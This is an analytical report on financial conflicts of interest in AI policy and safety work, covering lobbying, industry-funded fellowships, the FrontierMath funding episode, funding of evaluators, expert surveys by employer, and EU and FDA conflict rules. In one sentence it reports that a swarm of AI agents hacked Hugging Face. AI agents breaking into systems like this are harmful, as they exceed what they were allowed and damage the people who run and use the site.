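Investors and executives who want lighter regulation have spent heavily too, mostly on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Common Dreams, Brockman and his wife were the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into political groups of its own.

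On the opposite side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. These sums are much larger than Horizon's first grant, but smaller than the at least $580 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety work of all kinds, much of it for technical research.

People from Andreessen Horowitz have also been appointed to government posts. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner, became a White House adviser on AI. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner, and the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the President's science and technology council. The Revolving Door Project, which compiled these names, regards the council as a way for the industry to lobby without lobbyists. As with Horizon's fellows, the jobs are documented, but their effect on any particular decision is mostly inferred. However, officials from a venture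 capital firm can have a more direct financial tie than the fellows if they keep investments in AI companies, since a fellow may own no such shares even when the fellow's donor does.

### Fellowships and research paid for by AI companies

Some companies fund experts without a foundation in between. Politico reported in December 2023 that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed several AI fellows in Senate offices with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The association, which had run science fellowships in Congress for decades, acted as an intermediary between the companies and the fellows. But the companies had an immediate interest in the bills Senate staff were working on, which makes the tie more direct than Moskovitz's.

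Britain has a similar programme for engineers, which the government announced in July 2025. It is funded by a $1 million grant from Meta to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The fellows spend a year in government building tools from open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta had done more than almost any other American company to promote such models, so it would benefit if officials came to prefer them. Its competitors would benefit too, because departments can use any company's open models. The conflict would be more serious if a fellow advised ministers on how to regulate open models, but the announced work was technical.

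Companies can also hire academics directly. In March 2026 Anthropic set up an in-house think tank of about 30 people, including Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia. In *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, Clark, who leads the think tank, told Field that the company saw its spending on safety research as "a profit center" because customers pay for trust. He also said that he and Dario Amodei had agreed on the importance of publishing results that could embarrass the company. If no such results appear, outsiders won't know whether the company has held any back.

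### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Governments and journalists use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to judge how fast AI is improving. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks this progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished and very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for the problems, but Epoch's original paper did not mention this.

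On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch updated the paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support. The following month, a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained on the online forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

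Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted this had been a mistake. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

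Access to a benchmark can distort a company's score even if the company keeps a promise not to train on the problems. If its researchers build ten versions of a model and release the one that does best on the benchmark, that version's score will probably exaggerate how good it is at other mathematics.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. The gap between that and the score OpenAI had announced shows why a funder's announcement is a poor substitute for an independent test. It doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems. OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power, the public model was not the same as the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch used a different selection of problems.

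Epoch promised to tell contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. It now publishes what OpenAI owns and can see, and it withholds the solutions to some of the problems from OpenAI, including 20 in the hardest tier. It still accepts money from large AI labs, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

### METR and Redwood Research

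METR, the non-profit that grew out of Christiano's testing team, tests how well models can carry out long tasks by themselves and reviews labs' risk assessments. It has a stricter funding policy. It told Transformer in March 2026 that it does not take money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It added that it usually applies much tighter limits and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

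The labs have still given METR free access to models and computing credits to run them. This is practical, because testing a frontier model can be expensive and the company can provide the computing power at little cost to itself. But an evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose early access to the next model. Refusing cash does not protect METR from that risk or remove personal ties, such as those of its founder, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI.

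Money from foundations can create less obvious conflicts. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following summer, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to help analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Coefficient Giving, one of Redwood's largest funders, had close links to OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI still chose Redwood, which suggests that the company was not very worried about bias, and nobody seems to have shown that the analysis was biased.

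Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. He expects some of the experts philanthropy pays for will eventually become government regulators. He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", saying it did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the labs.

### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Berger's denial may become harder to maintain as Anthropic's employees start to give away their wealth. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of theirs. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that these pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion. By June, according to Fortune, the valuation had risen to $965 billion, which would make the pledges worth roughly $97 billion if the founders' stakes had not changed. Many other employees have probably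 promised to give at least 10% of their income to charity.

Most of this money has yet to arrive, and some may never come. The share price could fall before the co-founders' one-year limit on selling ends. Much of what they give will probably go to causes such as global health. But AI safety is a small field, so even a small fraction of $97 billion would transform it.

Anthropic's safety policy recommends independent reviews of companies' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, acknowledged on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic shares, as the policy requires, but still rely on donors whose wealth is mainly Anthropic shares. The question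 of who pays will also arise for evaluators who work inside the labs and for any audits that the law requires.

Donors may also favour groups that help Anthropic manage risks over groups that want it to stop building more powerful models. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. A funder might also turn down PauseAI US because it disagrees with the group's strategy, and an outsider could not easily tell the two reasons apart.

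The likely recipients have very different rules on donations. Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had not published conflict-of-interest policies for donations from lab staff. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses corporate money from frontier developers and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. Transformer has a stake in the subject, since Coefficient is its main funder.

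Even a strict rule can miss money that arrives indirectly. Coefficient now runs funds that pool money from several donors, and it invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join. An Anthropic employee could give to its AI safety fund, which could then make a grant to an evaluator that would have refused a direct donation from that employee. To apply its rule consistently, the evaluator would have to ask Coefficient who had given to the fund.

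## Whether views on AI risk follow employers and money

Each side of the argument about AI risk claims that money explains the other side's views. Some critics accuse the frontier labs of exaggerating the danger to win rules that burden their competitors, while others accuse companies and investors of playing it down to avoid rules. Surveys find that experts' answers vary with where they work, but most of the gaps are modest and don't all point the same way. Even a large gap would not show that a salary or a shareholding had changed anyone's mind.

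### The rival accusations

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear that AI could cause human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists then used that fear to argue for damaging laws.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a broader charge that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from the economist Bruce Yandle between Baptists, who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers, who made money from the ban. Andreessen applied the term "bootleggers" to AI chief executives who would profit if government licences protected them from start-ups, and to people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI.

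In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

All three accusers have interests of their own, though their accusations may still be right. Ng runs a fund that backs AI start-ups, Andreessen's firm invests in many companies that strict rules could burden, and Sacks had kept hundreds of technology investments. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of corporate figures whose warnings about regulatory capture seem to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen among others.

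Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, made the opposite accusation in 2025, saying that many people at the big companies were playing down the risk in public. One European expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Tran and colleagues describe research that compares AI companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries because all of them fund academic work and sponsor academic events.

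Companies may also exaggerate AI's capabilities to attract investors. A company that warns that its model is dangerously capable is also advertising the model's capabilities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at labs, universities and elsewhere. The more sceptical ones pointed out that labs have a reason to over-promise because they answer to investors.

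Critics can accuse the same company of both exaggerating the danger and playing it down. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, and the next year it opposed California's SB 1047. A company could do this out of self-interest, supporting rules it can meet more easily than its rivals and opposing those that would slow it down. It could also sincerely think that the first proposal was sensible and the others were badly drafted.

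This makes it hard to predict which way a lab employee's shares will bias them. An OpenAI researcher who calls AI dangerous may raise the value of their stock if investors are impressed or if new rules keep rivals out, but may lower it if legislators respond by delaying OpenAI's next model. People outside the labs have interests too. A safety researcher at a non-profit depends on donors who take the danger seriously, and a professor with a start-up may not want legislators to take it seriously.

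### Surveys that separate experts by employer

The clearest comparison comes from McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Between August and October 2024 they surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for, or presented at, one of 21 AI conferences. About 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company, which is roughly 670 and 210 people. Pew Research Center (2025), the polling organisation that ran the survey, published these results for the two groups:

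| Answer | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 55% | 63% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 17% | 10% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 12% |
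| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 75% | 80% |

The widest gap, 21 percentage points, is on trust in companies. Company experts were partly judging their own employers or similar firms, so either loyalty or first-hand experience could explain the gap. The gap on whether AI's effect will be positive is only 8 points, barely more than chance could produce between groups of this size. Men and women differed much more on that question, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting a positive effect. If the company group had a larger share of men, that would explain part of its optimism.

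Both groups had similar confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If company experts were mainly trying to protect their employers from regulation, one might expect them to have less confidence.

Only 12% of the people Pew sampled completed the survey. Nobody has reliable figures for the make-up of the AI profession, so the results are unweighted and represent only the people who answered. Four in ten respondents were students, some of whom presumably hoped to work for the companies they were judging.

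A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), found almost no difference between sectors on the risk of human extinction. Among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was 5% in both industry and academia. It was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it, so attention to the subject seems to have mattered more than sector.

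Respondents to the survey also estimated how likely AI that outperforms humans was to have good or bad long-run effects. Those in industry gave a median probability of 30% to a good outcome and 12.75% to an extremely good one, slightly above the academics' 25% and 10%. The medians for both groups were 15% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one.

Equal medians can hide differences among the people with the most extreme views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the survey's 2,778 respondents answered a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The medians don't show whether that minority was larger in industry or in academia.

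Severin Field, who led the 25 interviews, had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
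| AI that beats the best human scientists is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry experts were a little more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but less likely to think safety work is a waste of time. On the first three statements, safety researchers differed from both groups much more than the two groups differed from each other. What people work on seems to matter more here than whether they work for a company or a university.

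The groups were tiny, however. The averages are consistent with groups of seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry (for example, 11 points divided among seven people is 1.57 each). Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship programme.

None of these surveys separates the frontier labs from other companies or reports answers by how much stock people hold. A software engineer at a bank and a researcher at OpenAI would both count as industry. Field and colleagues do separate the labs, but they interviewed very few people, of whom seven worked at a frontier lab, four used to and nine were at universities. The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI systems that can do AI research themselves, whereas academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. The people least worried about such systems were largely academics.

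The lab researchers in these interviews expected faster and more dangerous progress than the academics did, while company experts in the Pew survey were slightly more optimistic about AI's effects. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that AI will soon become dangerous, that it will do a great deal of good, and that their own employer is the company most likely to handle it well. Neither "company staff play down the risk" nor "company staff exaggerate it" summarizes these results well.

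The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In its first results, published in 2025, it reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the labs had predicted. Those executives have the largest financial stakes in the debate and also some of the best information, and either could explain the gap.

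People at companies may also be harder to survey. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, those who responded were more likely to work in academia than those who didn't (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). If the company employees who do answer are unusually willing to talk about AI risk, their answers may not be typical of their colleagues'.

### Selection, influence and knowledge

Views differ between employers partly because people choose jobs that suit the views they already hold. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the labs. Dean Ball, for example, opposed SB 1047 before he joined the White House or OpenAI. Selection can shift averages a lot. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the figure from the researchers Grace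 and colleagues surveyed. This is probably partly because people who spend an evening on the subject tend to be worried about it already.

Employers and pay can also change what even honest people believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the evidence from a real accident case. One student played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each privately guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses were nearly $19,000 higher than the defendants' when the students learned their roles before reading the evidence, and about $7,000 higher when they learned them afterward. The students had not chosen their sides and all had the same evidence, so selection and inside knowledge can't explain the result. Having a stake seems to have changed how they read the case.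 Whether the effect is as strong among AI researchers is unknown.

Academics face career pressures too. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about self-improving AI because they fear losing funding. A PhD student said that anyone who raised it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". These pressures could partly explain academics' scepticism.

Insiders may also know more than outsiders. A former lab researcher said people inside the labs had seen how fast the systems improved and how one argument for slow progress after another turned out wrong. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind AI safety. But this link is hard to interpret, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

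These explanations make different predictions about a researcher who moves from a university to a lab.

| Explanation | When the person's view changes | After they leave and sell their shares | Accuracy of their forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They chose an employer who shared their view | Before the move, if at all | Little change | About the same as similar people elsewhere |
| The employer or the pay changed their view | After the move, and more for people with more at stake | The change fades | Worse, in the direction that suits the employer |
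| They learned something at work | After the move, as they see internal evidence | The change lasts until the evidence is out of date | Better |

The most useful data would be private forecasts by the same people before and after they change jobs. Suppose 100 researchers each forecast a different event, such as a model passing a difficult test within a year. Their average probability is 10% before they join a lab and 30% six months after. Selection alone would not produce this change, but both influence and knowledge could. If about 30 of the events then happen, the researchers probably learned something useful at the lab. If only 10 happen, the lab's influence probably made their forecasts worse.

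Such a study would need a comparison group of people who stayed at universities, because everyone's forecasts change as AI improves. It would also need forecasts of events that happen soon and often enough to score, so it couldn't use forecasts of human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *Visions, Values, Voices* (2025). If 3% of a group that size moved to a lab each year, there would be about 120 people to follow, which is a manageable number. Nobody seems to have published a study like this.

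Researchers could also ask Anthropic's employees the same questions about AI risk before and after they sell stock. A sale would shrink the employees' financial stake without changing their access to inside information. Employees who sell early may already be less confident in the company, but comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones would partly correct for that.

Comparing current and former staff is easier but less informative. The four former lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views. People often leave a company because they disagree with it, so without forecasts from before they left, one can't tell whether leaving changed their minds.

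### Studies of medical and tobacco research

Medicine has a much longer record of research on experts' financial ties. In the mid-1990s, doctors argued about whether calcium-channel blockers, a class of drugs for high blood pressure and chest pain, increased the risk of heart attacks. Stelfox, Chua and colleagues (*Conflict of Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists*, 1998) collected 70 articles and letters from the debate. They classified the authors as supportive, neutral or critical, then asked them about their ties to drug companies. Among those who replied, 96% of the supportive authors had a financial relationship with a company that made the drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critics.

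That gap is much wider than any in the AI surveys, but it doesn't show that money caused the supportive views. A company looking for a speaker will naturally invite a doctor who already likes its drug, and a doctor who has run the company's trials may have seen better evidence. The study also found that every supportive author had a tie to some drug company, whatever it made, compared with 43% of the critics. Supportive authors might have been more comfortable with the industry in general, or more prominent and so more often sought out. And more than a third of the critics took a position that could hurt a company they had dealt with.

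In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of research on whether passive smoking damages health. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) reached that conclusion. The association between industry ties and this conclusion remained after Barnes and Bero accounted for the reviews' quality, topic, publication date and peer-review status.

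The researchers could not account for what the authors had believed before they took the industry's money. Tobacco companies had good reason to seek out scientists who already doubted the evidence and pay them to write more. Still, ties to the industry predicted a review's conclusion very well. Anyone who wanted the truth about passive smoking would have done well to ignore the 31 reviews by scientists with those ties, whether the money had changed their views or only helped them publish views they already held.

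Interests can also show up in the evidence people cite. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Hemmerich and co-authors, who found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and on work that had not been peer reviewed. Tran and colleagues found that every type of group commenting on AI rules cited its own work, although a few organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

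The tobacco studies are an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. First, tobacco companies clearly wanted to hear that smoke was harmless, but people disagree about what an AI lab wants to hear. Second, scientists have since established that passive smoking is harmful, which shows which group of authors was wrong. Nobody can yet check experts' opinions about catastrophic AI risk this way.

### How much weight to give an interested expert

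An official might adjust for a known interest with simple arithmetic. Suppose the official must decide whether an AI system is safe and starts with even odds. Of 1,000 such systems, 500 would then be safe and 500 unsafe.

If 500 of 1,000 systems are safe, a disinterested but fallible expert who calls 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe systems safe will give that verdict to 400 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones. The expert's verdict of "safe" therefore raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 80%.

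Now suppose the expert has a stake in the answer "safe", and says it 95% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. This expert approves 475 safe systems and 300 unsafe ones. Only about 61% of the approved systems are safe, so the official learns fairly little from an approval. But the expert calls only 25 safe systems unsafe, along with 200 unsafe ones, so a system called "unsafe" has a 200 in 225 chance of being unsafe, or about 89%. The warning is more convincing than the same warning from the disinterested expert, because it goes against the expert's interest.

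This works only if the official knows which answer the expert's interest favours. The reverse would hold for an expert with an equally strong stake in "unsafe", and an official who did not know which kind of expert was speaking would have to average the two cases.

| Expert's interest | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is unsafe | Chance it is safe if the expert says "safe" | Chance it is unsafe if the expert says "unsafe" |
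|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Favours "safe" | 95% | 60% | 61% | 89% |
| Favours "unsafe" | 40% | 5% | 89% | 61% |
| Equally likely to favour either | 67.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

If officials don't know which way a lab employee is biased, they should give a "safe" verdict and a warning the same modest weight, with no extra weight for speaking against one's interest. Guessing the direction wrong is worse than not knowing it. An official who assumes that the employee wants to say "safe" will treat a warning as 89% reliable, but if the employee actually gains from alarm, perhaps because strict rules would keep out competitors, the right figure is 61%.

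The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI experts. Still, the example suggests that the adjustment works better for narrow questions than for broad ones. A lab employee who tests their own company's model before release usually has an interest in finding it safe, while one who tests a rival's model may have the opposite interest. But when someone at a lab says that AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, it is much harder to say whether the claim helps or hurts their finances.

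Asking several experts helps less when they have the same stake in the answer. If two disinterested experts independently say "safe", the probability of safety rises to 94%. If both have a stake in that verdict, it rises to only 71%, and to less if they work together and have seen the same data. A letter from hundreds of employees of one company is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

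### Whether judging motives replaces judging arguments

One objection to this is that an argument is good or bad whoever makes it. If Ng says a bill would damage open-source software, the right response is to read the bill rather than look up his investments. The objection holds whenever the listener can check the argument, and people can at least partly check many of the arguments about AI risk.

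In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into premises. The researchers made no claim about anyone's motives. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and the models classified 82% as real contradictions. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causal claims, and seldom about values.

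Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agree about what current systems can do, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects, for example, that personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Meta would benefit if legislators believed him, but that doesn't affect whether such a filter would work, which engineers could test by building one and trying to get past it.

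Motives matter more when the listener has to take something on trust. In 76% of the conclusions that Koçak and colleagues examined, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise. Lab employees also refer to unpublished tests that outsiders cannot see. An official who hears that internal results are reassuring has only the speaker's word to go on, so it is reasonable to ask what the speaker stands to gain. If the speaker has a known interest, the official has good reason to ask for the data but little reason to reject the conclusion if the data hold up.

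People can also easily cite motives to dismiss only the experts they already disagree with, because nearly everyone with relevant expertise has a salary, grant, shares or reputation that depends on how the debate over AI risk turns out. A fair test is whether they are equally skeptical of experts on their own side.

Legislators can settle some of the accusations without deciding who is sincere. Whether a bill protects large companies from start-ups depends largely on whom it covers and what compliance would cost them. Almost no start-up could have afforded to train a model expensive enough to fall under SB 1047, but the bill's critics argued that it would discourage large companies from releasing models that start-ups could build on. A legislator could assess both points by reading the bill and asking start-ups which models they use.

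## Rules for using experts with ties, and their measured effects

Governments can exclude experts who have certain ties, make them disclose the ties, or change who chooses and pays them. The European Union excludes some people from the scientific panel that advises on its AI law and makes the panel's members publish their interests. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, so it matters who will choose and pay those evaluators. Hardly anyone has measured the effects of these rules in AI, so the best evidence comes from drug approval, laboratory experiments and pollution control.

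### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can warn the office about dangerous models, help design tests, and advise on which models are risky enough to need the strictest rules. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June.

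Members of the scientific panel must be independent of every company or other body that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), this means they may not work for a provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) imposed this test from the day a candidate applied. It also ruled out contracts with providers without specifying that they must be ones that could affect independence. Read literally, it would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with a provider.

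There is no cooling-off period. A researcher who left OpenAI a week before applying could pass the test, but would have to declare the old job. The form covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years. It also covers patents, past testimony, and any relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child. Candidates must declare current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or any that carry at least 5% of a company's votes. The form doesn't mention stock options, though a general question at the end should cover them.

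Former employees may still be bound by agreements they signed at the lab, which are contracts with a provider. A promise never to criticise OpenAI would clearly affect someone's independence, while an ordinary promise to keep trade secrets probably would not, but the regulation leaves that to the Commission's judgement.

Declaring an interest does not disqualify anyone. If the Commission decides that a declared interest creates a conflict, it can reject the candidate or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. It publishes members' declarations but takes steps to keep them out of search engine results.

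These rules have not kept people with lab experience off the panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, as members. It also lists Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR AI. Both organisations have tested models for the labs. The ban covers an expert's own contracts with a provider but doesn't clearly cover those of the expert's employer, though the form has a question about support for the institution where a candidate does research.

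A single panel member has limited power, because a majority of the panel must support a formal warning about a model and a third must support a request for a company's internal information. The members who draft an opinion have more influence, so the Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it chooses them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, thinks these rules are too weak. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* objects to managing conflicts at all, and quotes a former head of the US workplace safety agency who said a conflict of interest "must be eliminated".

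Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the act, disagrees. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he argues that the best people often have research grants or testing contracts from industry. He would accept such people on the panel if enough other members had no such ties and the panel as a whole was impartial.

Zenner was more worried about nationality. At least four-fifths of the members must be citizens of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries must have at least one member if qualified people apply, and can have at most three. The published list has 11 members from elsewhere, one fewer than the limit, so the four-fifths rule may not have kept anyone out. But seven countries, including France and Germany, have the maximum of three. That limit may well have kept more expertise off the panel than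 the ban on working for a lab, since many people at the labs would not have given up their jobs for part-time advisory work anyway.

### Votes on drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used experts with industry ties for decades. Its advisory committees of outside scientists discuss new drugs in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve them, though the agency makes the final decision. Many of these scientists consult for drug companies or own shares in them.

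*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings. Recusals occurred in about 1% of committee members' appearances.

The researchers then recounted the votes on particular drugs without the members who had conflicts. At the 43 meetings where this was possible, the vote would have been less favourable to the drug at 31, more favourable at 8 and the same at 4, but the outcome would not have changed at any of them. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over weak disclosure, so finding no changed outcomes was inconvenient for his employer.

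Many of the votes were unanimous or nearly so, and removing a few people from a lopsided vote rarely changes the outcome. Members' ties to companies can matter a lot in a close vote. At a 2005 meeting about the safety of three painkillers, members who had consulted for the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. In a later review of cancer drugs, one of six votes would have gone the other way, according to the Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

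The FDA also automatically excluded people with very large investments, such as more than $100,000 in an affected company. The study is therefore weak evidence of how someone with millions of dollars of stock would vote.

A larger study found that the kind of tie matters. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company that made the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. The votes of members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ clearly from those of members with no ties.

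If half of the members without ties voted for a drug, odds 1.49 times as high would mean that about 60% of those tied only to its maker voted for it. Odds 4.97 times as high would mean about 83%. As with the studies of blood-pressure drugs and passive smoking, these results don't show that the ties caused the difference.

In AI, a former OpenAI employee whose only stake is in OpenAI resembles the members with ties to one company. An independent tester who works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google resembles the members with ties to several, and may be a safer choice to judge a model from any one of those labs. Under the EU's test, a contract with one lab counts the same as contracts with five, although people can see the difference in the published declarations.

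The drug committees in these studies were usually judging one company's product, so the results provide little evidence about bias in decisions on how strict the rules should be for every lab. An expert who works for all the labs has no reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but may have a reason to oppose a rule that would cost all of them money.

### What the FDA loses by excluding people

The FDA commissioned *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) to learn whether it could find equally good experts without conflicts. Ackerley and colleagues scored 124 committee members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members who had needed a waiver for a financial conflict scored 0.40 on average, and the others scored 0.31. But among those with waivers, the most expert did not have the largest conflicts.

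The researchers also looked for replacements for 17 of the members who had waivers. They found 70 candidates who were at least as expert by the same measure, but concluded that many would need waivers too and that building a panel without conflicts was "speculative". The researchers did not ask the candidates whether they would serve. Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

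Both sides had a stake in the answer, since the FDA was defending its waivers and the groups wanted to end them. The scoring was also crude, because a long list of publications doesn't show that someone understands the drug under discussion. Publication counts would be an even worse measure for AI, where some of the most knowledgeable people work at labs that publish little.

Congress tightened the rules in 2007, and the FDA then struggled to fill vacancies, particularly on its drug committees, according to the Pink Sheet's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. The rules may not have been the only cause, since a 2008 review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency relied heavily on word of mouth to find members and might have had less trouble if it had searched more widely.

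Waivers now seem to be rare. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined the 17 most recent meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between 2018 and 2025 with about 29 members invited to each. The FDA recused members 15 times and granted one financial waiver. It also let members take part seven times despite an apparent lack of impartiality. The committees can evidently meet with almost no waivers, but nobody has shown whether this makes their advice better or worse.

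The pool of possible experts is much smaller in AI. A drug company may need dozens of university hospitals to run its trials, so many doctors come to know a type of drug well. Far fewer people outside the labs have tested a frontier model before its release. A panel that excludes current lab employees loses their knowledge of the newest models. If it also excludes former employees and everyone who has tested models for a lab, it could be left with very few people who have done the work.

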